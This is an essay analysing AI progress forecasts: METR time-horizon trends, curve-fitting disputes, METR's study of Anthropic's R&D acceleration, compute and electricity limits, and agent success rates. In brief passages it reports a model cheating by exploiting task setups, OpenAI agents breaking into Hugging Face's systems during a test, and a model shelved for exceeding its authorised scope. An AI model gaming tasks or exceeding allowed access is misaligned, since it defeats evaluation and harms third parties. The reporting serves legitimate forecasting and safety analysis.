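Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3, but the results aren't strictly comparable. Epoch corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all its problems. The correction cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, and the score of 97.6% is for the corrected set. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, reports two scores for the same model on the same day. Astra got 62.7% with the foundation's standard test software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of earlier steps. The rise from 0.5% at release to 99.9% therefore reflects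 a change of software as well as a change of model.

Even with perfect measurements, a benchmark's lifetime depends on how its designers chose the questions. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months. Models will take about a year to progress from the easiest questions to the hardest if those are three doublings apart, and three years if they are nine doublings apart. Models can therefore master a series of benchmarks at shorter and shorter intervals while AI improves at a constant rate, for the same reason that the gaps between hand-picked milestones can shrink.

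### Why several curves fit the same data

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four kinds of curve to METR's results. He used a single statistical model to estimate how difficult the tasks were, how able the AI models were and how their ability grew over time. The four curves fitted the data about equally well but led to different dates. The table gives his average estimates of when AI will reach 50% time horizons of one month and 125 years. He connects the 125-year horizon with forecasts of fully automated coding.

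| Growth of the time horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Superexponential, power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Superexponential, quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The fourth curve, which levels off, almost never reaches either target. Among the other three, the choice of curve moves the date for the one-month target by ten months and the date for the 125-year target by more than two and a half years. A forecaster can therefore ignore the curve's shape when a target is one or two doublings away, but not when it is many doublings away.

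Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Using Bayesian statistics, he started with a range of plausible dates and updated it with METR's data. The range hardly changed, so the data contained almost no information about when the curve would reach infinity.

A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit those older results badly. Moss then repeated the analysis with all the data and again found very similar fits. The longer record has a visible kink that a single smooth curve fits poorly. He wanted to test two straight lines with a break around the release of o1, the first model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, but didn't.

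Moss's results also show how much the estimated level of the time horizon depends on the statistical method. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated an 80% time horizon of 42 minutes, while Moss estimated about 5 minutes for a task picked at random from those of a given length. A statistician who works with METR had built a third model, which gave 80% time horizons for recent systems about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's figure was so low because Moss had treated experts' guesses about task length as measured times. By his recollection, people had completed and timed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks. Under exponential growth, the disagreement moves Moss's date for an 80% time horizon of one month by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030.

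Another problem is that METR's formula assumes each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models, without making that assumption. They found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises more regularly. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's scale shows both as a tenfold increase. Their method was also better than METR's at predicting results on tasks left out of the estimates.

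METR's chart is still a good record of ability on these tasks, even if its labels in minutes are misleading for models it places between 2 and 30 minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their own estimates of each model's ability, suitably rescaled, the points nearly matched METR's.

The problem could get worse for forecasts because nobody knows how difficulty changes with length beyond the longest current tasks. If tasks that take a person a month are hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, a small gain in ability would raise the time horizon from one week to one month, and the doubling time would appear to shrink sharply. If month-long tasks are much harder, the time horizon could stall even while AI improves as fast as before. Lifland and Jurkovic's argument that doublings get easier as tasks get longer is a claim about how difficulty changes in this unknown range.

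### METR's study of Anthropic

It is hard to tell from test scores whether AI progress is accelerating, so it helps to look for a cause. Many people who expect continuing acceleration think AI will speed up AI research, which will produce better AI, which will speed up research further. METR's study of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most direct outside test of this idea so far.

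METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They had scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and about 15 interviews with employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

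METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers statistical error but not all of the analysts' choices. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR varied those choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

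These results help explain why the public ECI looks steady. Part of the difference comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic's last published estimate, in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and METR got 1.9 after adding newer internal models. In the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the acceleration is real and dangerous, but concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in early 2026 with no lasting change in the rate. An acceleration at one company also needn't show up in the industry's best score, since a company can improve faster by catching up.

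METR also warned that the index might overstate the gains because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period might have been unusually slow. But the index would understate the future pace of progress if Anthropic automates more of its research.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI. METR describes this share as very uncertain, and outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*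 (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

The timing complicates the explanation. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says the line through Anthropic's scores suddenly became about twice as steep around October 2025. But METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew later. Rodriguez mentions hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as causes that might have started the acceleration but could not have sustained it for a year. If so, AI replaced these causes as they faded, and the total stayed near twice the earlier rate. That would be an important change in how the company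 works, but a chart of the scores would show only one change of slope.

Employees' estimates are much higher. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were right, Amdahl's law means they could be consistent with only a doubling in the overall pace of progress. If staff work took up 55% of the time needed to develop a better model, and waiting for experiments and training runs took up the rest, making staff 12 times as fast would make the whole process only twice as fast.

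Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated the speedup from code output instead of polls. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and from this Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

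Rising inputs could also explain faster progress without a feedback loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes about 46% (range 31% to 71%) of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. It also assumes that research labour more than doubles each year. Like Moore's law, the trend depends on growing inputs, and progress speeds up if companies increase them faster.

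How companies use their computing power can matter as much as how much they have. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, argues that the faster pace since 2024 will probably not last. Companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed. Its share of spending could grow very quickly while it was small, but can't keep doing so once it is a large part of the total. The author expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. So far, the ECI and METR's November update don't show a slowdown.

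METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. That rules out the simplest version of the input explanation for Anthropic since October 2025, but not for the industry-wide speed-up in 2024. Computing may still have contributed to Anthropic's progress. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and computing power grew as before, the 46% share implies that the time horizon would grow only 1.46 times as fast. A doubling time of 131 days would fall to about 90 days.

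### When a feedback loop keeps accelerating

AI can speed up AI research without causing endless acceleration. Progress keeps accelerating only if each advance speeds up research by more than the difficulty of the next advance increases. For example, if each doubling of the time horizon makes research 10% faster, the next doubling will come sooner only if it takes less than 10% more work than the last.

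| Extra research needed for the next doubling | Change in the doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 9% shorter each time |
| 5% | 4.5% shorter each time |
| 10% | no change |
| 20% | 9% longer each time |

AI helps build better AI in all four cases, but the doubling time keeps shrinking only in the first two. In the third, the feedback loop produces ordinary exponential growth. Nobody has good estimates of either number for today's AI systems.

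METR's finding of a doubled pace doesn't settle which case applies. If AI tools doubled the speed of research once, a four-month doubling time would fall to two months and stay there. For the doubling time to keep falling, the next generation of tools would have to speed up research further, by more than the greater difficulty of the work slowed it down.

METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, computing or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic's staff said AI mainly assisted researchers and rarely made fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. The poor results on judgment in the November update point to one possible bottleneck. If AI writes code and runs experiments ever faster but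 people still have to decide which experiments are worth running, their decisions will take up a growing share of the time.

Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this feedback loop is, as Rodriguez describes it, the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The company said in August that its models hadn't reached it. But METR examined internal data and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the company's models as of 15 July already had. Even a company that has clearly passed this threshold could be progressing at a faster but constant rate. To show that the doubling time is still shrinking, its scores would have to rise faster than the steeper trend that began in October 2025, on tests hard enough to measure its newest models.

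## When will the AI trend slow, and could anyone tell in advance?

AI progress can't stay exponential forever. People have tried to estimate how much longer the trend will last by looking for signs of slowing in the measurements, applying rules of thumb about how long trends last, and studying the money, chips and electricity it depends on.

### Why the start of an S-curve looks exponential

The usual formula for a sigmoid is the logistic function:

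x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and m is the time of the inflection point, when x reaches half of L. Long before m, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and the formula becomes

x(t) ≈ L · e^(−rm) · e^(rt)

This is ordinary exponential growth. L and m now appear only in the product L · e^(−rm), which stays the same if the ceiling L is twice as high and the inflection m comes one doubling time later. Early measurements can therefore determine the product very precisely without determining L or m separately.

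The table shows three curves that start at one hour and double every four months at first.

| Months | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,024 hours | Ceiling of 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 4 hours | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 16 hours | 15.8 | 12.8 |
| 24 | 64 hours | 60 | 32 |
| 32 | 256 hours | 205 | 51 |

One sigmoid's ceiling is 16 times as high as the other's, but after 16 months the two curves differ by only about a fifth. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, would easily cover both. The difference becomes obvious only around month 24, when the lower curve is already halfway to its ceiling.

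A sigmoid's proportional growth rate is r · (1 − x/L), where x is the current level and L is the ceiling, so it falls from the beginning. It is down by a quarter when x reaches a quarter of the ceiling, and by half at the inflection point. On a logarithmic chart, the line gradually gets less steep, without a sudden turn.

### An inflection point in June 2025?

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that a sigmoid would have its inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues' curve put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

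That date implies a low ceiling. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. A sigmoid is above half its ceiling after the inflection point, and this one typically missed the data by only about five minutes, so its ceiling can't have been much more than five and a half hours.

They also proposed a second model, which divides AI progress into two technologies. One is the base model, which learns from large amounts of text, and the other is the training that teaches it to reason at length before answering. In simplified form,

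time horizon = γ1 · base · (1 + γ2 · reasoning)

where base and reasoning each follow their own sigmoid and γ1 and γ2 are constants. Because the two parts multiply, their growth rates roughly add up. If each doubles every year, the product quadruples every year, and when one part levels off, the product only doubles. A technology that has just started to improve can therefore hide the fact that an older one has stopped.

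Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points first grows exponentially, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last inflection. When they fitted their two-part model, the base part inflected in November 2024 and the reasoning part in June 2026. The model's projection stayed close to METR's until July 2026 and then flattened. They accept that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would add a new sigmoid and keep growth going, and they leave others to judge whether one is likely.

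They said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. *Position*, a later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, has the same aim, although its full title is a flat claim that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

### What the next models did

The table lists METR's estimates for the last model in the fit and some later models. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, so the earlier and later values aren't strictly comparable.

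| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The paper's 15 models don't include Opus 4.5, although METR had already published that model's result when the paper came out. Including it would have weakened the case for a plateau, but by less than the headline figure suggests. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, its 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

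Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and its time horizon was more than twice the simple sigmoid's ceiling. The steady exponential was also too low. Extending a seven-month doubling time from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives about three and a half hours for February 2026, and the two-part model's projection was still nearly the same as METR's at that point. Mythos Preview then reached the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of under four months on a set that included longer tasks.

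Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, ranks the paper first in his list of wrongly predicted sigmoids, followed by forecasts of solar power and then the United Nations' projections of birth rates. The UN repeatedly projected that birth rates would level off, but they kept falling. The ranking is a little harsh on Ge and colleagues, who said they weren't making a forecast. But they did claim that the inflection had already passed, and the next few models made that very unlikely.

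### Minutes or logarithms of minutes

Much of the result came from the scale Ge and colleagues used. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the time horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their simple sigmoid to the time horizons themselves, minimising the squared error in minutes. GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes, so a curve that put it at zero would have a squared error of 16, the same as a curve that was off by 2.5% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

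The models released before 2025 therefore had almost no influence on the curve, even though they cover most of the period. The five models from 2025, out of 15 in total, largely determined the curve's three adjustable numbers. Those five data points were also uncertain. *How to game the METR plot* notes that in 2025 the best models' time horizons moved through the range of one to four hours, where METR had just 14 tasks.

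Fitting in minutes also gives the most weight to the least certain measurements. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes, more than an hour either side of the estimate, while an error of the same proportion for GPT-4 would be a few minutes. Logarithms are the better choice when errors are proportional to the value. The argument for fitting in minutes is that a plateau would show up in the newest models, and a fit to logarithms gives GPT-2 as much influence as GPT-5.

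The paper's comparison of fits doesn't settle the matter either. It measures the squared error in minutes for each curve.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Simple sigmoid | 27 |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 |

The last row can't be evidence against exponential growth. If γ2 is close to zero, the two-part model with exponentials turns into METR's exponential, so it could have fitted at least as well as METR's. It did much worse because the researchers fitted it to the AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks, then scored it on something else. They acknowledge that such comparisons aren't fair, and that all the curves were judged on the same data used to fit them.

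### How soon would a slowdown show?

Suppose the doubling time lengthened tomorrow from four months to eight. The best model's time horizon would be 1.7 times lower than the old trend implies after six months, and 2.8 times lower after a year. The interval for Opus 4.6 allowed for a true value 2.4 times lower than the estimate, so we couldn't detect the change from a single model for about a year.

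Several models together would show a slowdown more reliably than one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. Plausible errors could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. He couldn't test whether METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which may have happened and might bias the doubling time.

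Whether the AI trend appears to level off or shoot up can also depend on how a test is scored. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated by exploiting the way a task was set up. Counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, which would mean no progress since February. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR didn't endorse any of these figures.

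### Lindy's law

If we can't tell from the measurements when a trend will end, we can start from its age. Alexander suggests Lindy's law as the default for a trend that nobody understands, which means expecting it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A trend that is a years old will last at least b more years only if that share is no more than a/(a + b), and the chance of this is also a/(a + b). Therefore

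chance of ending within b years = 1 − a/(a + b)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and within seven more, 50%. He calls seven years the average remaining time, but it is the median. The average is infinite because the formula gives very long survival too much probability for the average to be finite. The 90% range for the remaining time is about four months to 133 years.

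The 22% depends heavily on which trend we mean. If we mean the rise of neural networks since 2012, the trend is 14 years old and has a 12.5% chance of ending within two years. If we mean the faster progress since 2024, the trend is less than three years old and the chance is above 40%. Lindy's law doesn't determine which of these to use. Alexander also applies it to the time until a trend "changes shape", and by that standard the count should probably restart in 2024, when progress sped up.

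A more basic problem with Lindy's law is that many things wear out. The law gives a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180, and we reject that because we know how people age. AI progress may be wearing out too, since each step has needed more computing power and money than the last. In 2004, when the clock speed of chips had been rising for 33 years, Lindy's law would have given a 6% chance of a stall within two years. An engineer who knew that small transistors were leaking current would have given a much higher figure.

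Alexander accepts most of this. He says the best method is to understand the process, doubts that his formula means much for AI, and offers it only to people who treat AI as a black box. The formula is useful for answering anyone who says the trend must end soon just because all trends end. That argument alone justifies about a 22% chance that the trend will end in the next two years, and anyone who gives a higher figure needs another reason.

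### Money and computing power

One such reason is the limit on spending. JPMorgan estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will spend about $900 billion on AI projects in 2026, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τα ηλεκτρικά δίκτυα είναι το αδύναμο σημείο της αμερικανικής κούρσας για ΑΙ* (2026). If that amount doubled every year, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029, or around 5% of world output. Companies might be able to fund another doubling or two, but they can't keep doubling their spending for ten years.

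Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the growth of computing power would slow well before the money ran out, because larger projects take longer. It estimated the time from planning to use as follows.

| Investment in computing | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
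| $10–30 billion | Very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | New leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing at the time, and that amount was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030. Taking the longer lead times into account, Epoch AI expected it to reach that level around 2035.

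Going from $15 billion to a trillion is less than two tenfold increases, so longer lead times would add less than two years if they only delayed the final project. The delay grows to five years because Epoch assumes that investors proceed in stages, paying for one expansion and waiting to see what the resulting models earn before committing to the next. If investors order the next stage before the results are in, much of the delay disappears.

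Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) reports that some developers now order power equipment years before a project has a customer or final approval. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before signing the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity. Epoch conceded that enough political will and upfront money could shorten lead times, but still expected a slowdown.

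### From slower computing to later milestones

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in computing would do to METR's trend. They begin with two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the computing power used for training, and A measures how efficiently the algorithms use it. The second equation describes how experiments, which use computing power E, improve the algorithms. β measures how much harder further improvements are to find as A rises, and λ measures how much additional experiments help.

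If E grows at a constant rate, A settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. Both A and C then depend on the growth of computing power. Whitfill and colleagues combine this with the fact that time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and conclude that

growth rate of time horizon = c · growth rate of computing power

where c is a constant. If computing power grows half as fast, the doubling time of the time horizon becomes twice as long.

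They applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, under which computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. In the resulting projection, AI reaches a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays more demanding targets longer because more of the progress they require happens at the slower pace. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months for two years and then every twelve months. AI reaches a target six doublings away in two years, with no delay. A target nine doublings away takes five years instead of three, and one twelve doublings away takes eight instead of four. A planned slowdown in 2028 therefore matters much more for forecasts of 2035 than for forecasts of 2027.

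The model assumes that computing power, not researchers' work, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research on a fixed stock of chips. METR concludes that faster growth in computing power used for training did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests that the constant c can change. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

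Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in the computing power used to train them. A larger training run raised the time horizon by a similar proportion across most of the range, though the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

Even if their model is right, progress may not slow as soon as construction does. Epoch AI estimated that companies could keep increasing the computing power used for training fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the computing power they already had.

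### Electricity, transformers and chips

Computing power depends on buildings, chips and electricity, and in much of the world electricity now takes the longest to get. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the main problem in the United States is moving electricity to where companies need it. The flagship site of OpenAI's Stargate project, in Abilene, Texas, will draw up to 1.2 gigawatts, about as much as 313,000 typical family homes use at peak demand.

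Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that a large American transmission line takes about ten years to plan, approve and build. One 102-mile line between Iowa and Wisconsin took 13 years because of lawsuits, objections to the route and conflicting state and federal rules. The United States added nearly 4,000 miles of high-voltage line in 2013 and fewer than 900 in 2024.

European developers face a similar wait. TechRadar's *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected* describes a survey in which large data centres waited an average of 6.1 years for a grid connection, and 1% of new or expanded sites got one within a year. Respondents expected the average to fall only to 5.6 years by 2031. The survey comes from AVK, which sells on-site power generation equipment and so benefits if customers expect long waits.

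Equipment is scarce too. Large transformers, which reduce the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level a site can use, take an average of 128 weeks to arrive, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey cited by Global Data Center Hub. The largest take 144 weeks. A data centre takes about two years to build, so a developer who orders the transformer when construction starts may finish the building before it has power.

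Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it requires many of the same parts. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* estimates that supply disruptions could cut the generating capacity available through the grid by 7% to 31% by 2030. These figures come from illustrative scenarios and aren't predictions.

Shortages of AI chips and memory may end sooner. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*, which summarises a report by the insurance broker Howden, says new factories should relieve these shortages by late 2027 or early 2028. It adds that a lack of power could stop new construction by 2030.

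The tenfold gap in that article's title compares growth rates. Since 2000, American data centres' demand for power has grown by 19% a year and the grid by 2%. But data centres accounted for only 5% of the grid's capacity in 2025. At these rates, they would need another 7% of 2025 capacity by 2030, while the grid would grow by about 10%. Those averages alone therefore don't imply that growth will halt, although AI demand is growing faster than the long-run average and is concentrated in a few regions.

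### The fast sites and the slow ones

Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, while a project of that size normally takes one to two years. It moved into an empty factory and used gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. This shows that much of the usual lead time isn't physically necessary, but most companies can't find a suitable empty factory, and the first phase of Colossus needed far less power than the sites now under construction.

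Meta's Hyperion data centre, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years and should be complete in late 2029 or 2030, according to Epoch AI. Developers can open such sites one building at a time, so some of the computing power becomes available much earlier.

In September 2026, Martucci reported in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that local opposition and shortages of equipment and skilled workers were threatening even projects backed by the largest technology companies. Britain will probably miss its target of tripling data-centre capacity to 6 gigawatts by 2030.

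These long waits allow anyone who follows manufacturers' published order books to see a slowdown in construction two or three years ahead, long before it affects a chart of time horizons. A transformer ordered at the end of 2026 will arrive around the middle of 2029, so nearly all the large transformers that will serve data centres in 2028 are already on order. But order books can't be used to predict what researchers will discover in the meantime, and better algorithms could make up for missing chips.

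### Pauses and postponed releases

In the second half of 2026, some companies chose to slow down. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a test. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI stopped further training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

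OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters reported that the company shelved the model because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead (thezvi, *AI #196*).

The effect on the overall trend was probably small. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a one-month delay leaves the best public model's time horizon about 18% shorter than it would otherwise have been on a given date, a difference far too small to see in METR's measurements. A year-long pause across the whole industry would mean missing more than three doublings, or a factor of about ten.

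No curve fitted to earlier models could have predicted these delays. But more capable agents caused the incidents that led to the pauses, so faster progress may make pauses more likely. A forecaster who expects AI to become dangerous quickly should also expect more attempts to slow it down, though competition between companies and countries could make those attempts fail.

Some of those attempts may become more systematic. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published a second essay calling for the industry to pace its progress. OpenAI has proposed doing this by tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If companies or governments agree on a limit based on a measure like this, the date of the next milestone will depend on where they set the limit and whether everyone keeps to it.

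## How long after a test score does practical use follow?

AI companies should be among the first to get practical work out of their models, because their staff have the newest versions, know how to use them and need few outside approvals. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how often its agents (AI programs that work through a task in many steps) complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

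Agents' success rates vary a lot by type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Their rates were 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

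An earlier OpenAI post, from September, explained how the company measured success. An AI classifier judged the outcome of each task, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The September post also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the later figures, because an agent can complete some tasks that take days and still fail at 65% of those that take four to eight hours. That failure rate shows how far the agents still are from a practical milestone, even after reaching a capability threshold.

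### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the companies' figures to estimate time horizons at 80% success. He gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He also estimates time horizons from ECI scores, counting every five points as a doubling. This gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the estimates from the companies' figures.

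Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upward because even a perfect agent would score below 100%. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and agents sometimes fail because a tool breaks. Without the adjustment, the gap would be wider.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. The table uses METR's formula, with task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups of tasks. These are the midpoints of each group's range on a logarithmic scale.

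| Month | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result matches Naam's figure, though partly by luck, since this calculation doesn't adjust for impossible tasks. At 50% success, the time horizon doubled about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. At 80% it hardly grew, because the success rate improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. Naam's claim that the gap is growing therefore depends on using the 80% threshold.

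The 80% figures are also fragile, because they extend a curve from tasks that take hours to tasks that take minutes. If the October success rate for the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% time horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16.

Some of the gap comes from how people's times are measured. As Naam acknowledges, METR timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, the factors of 33 and 41 could fall as low as 3.3 and 4.1. Errors in METR's timing are too small to explain the rest. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would lengthen METR's time horizons by 28% to 47%, which would widen the gap slightly.

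Comparing time horizons in minutes may also exaggerate the difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI changes little between 2 and 30 minutes on METR's tasks. If the same is true of the companies' tasks, a small improvement could raise an 80% time horizon from 9 minutes to 30.

Real work is still harder than most tests. Understanding AI points out that in a workplace, it isn't always clear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether someone has done it well. METR (2026) notes that it mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. It also found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about 2 minutes.

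A gap of 33 times is about five doublings, which would take 20 months if the time horizon doubles every four months. If experts' speed explains a factor of ten, closing the rest of the gap would take seven months. But if the 80% time horizon keeps doubling only every 19 months, as in the table above, closing the full gap would take eight years. We can't tell from OpenAI's figures which estimate is right, because researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents. They may have learned what agents do well, which would make the improvement look larger than it was, or started giving them harder work, which would make it look smaller.

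### How reliable does AI have to be?

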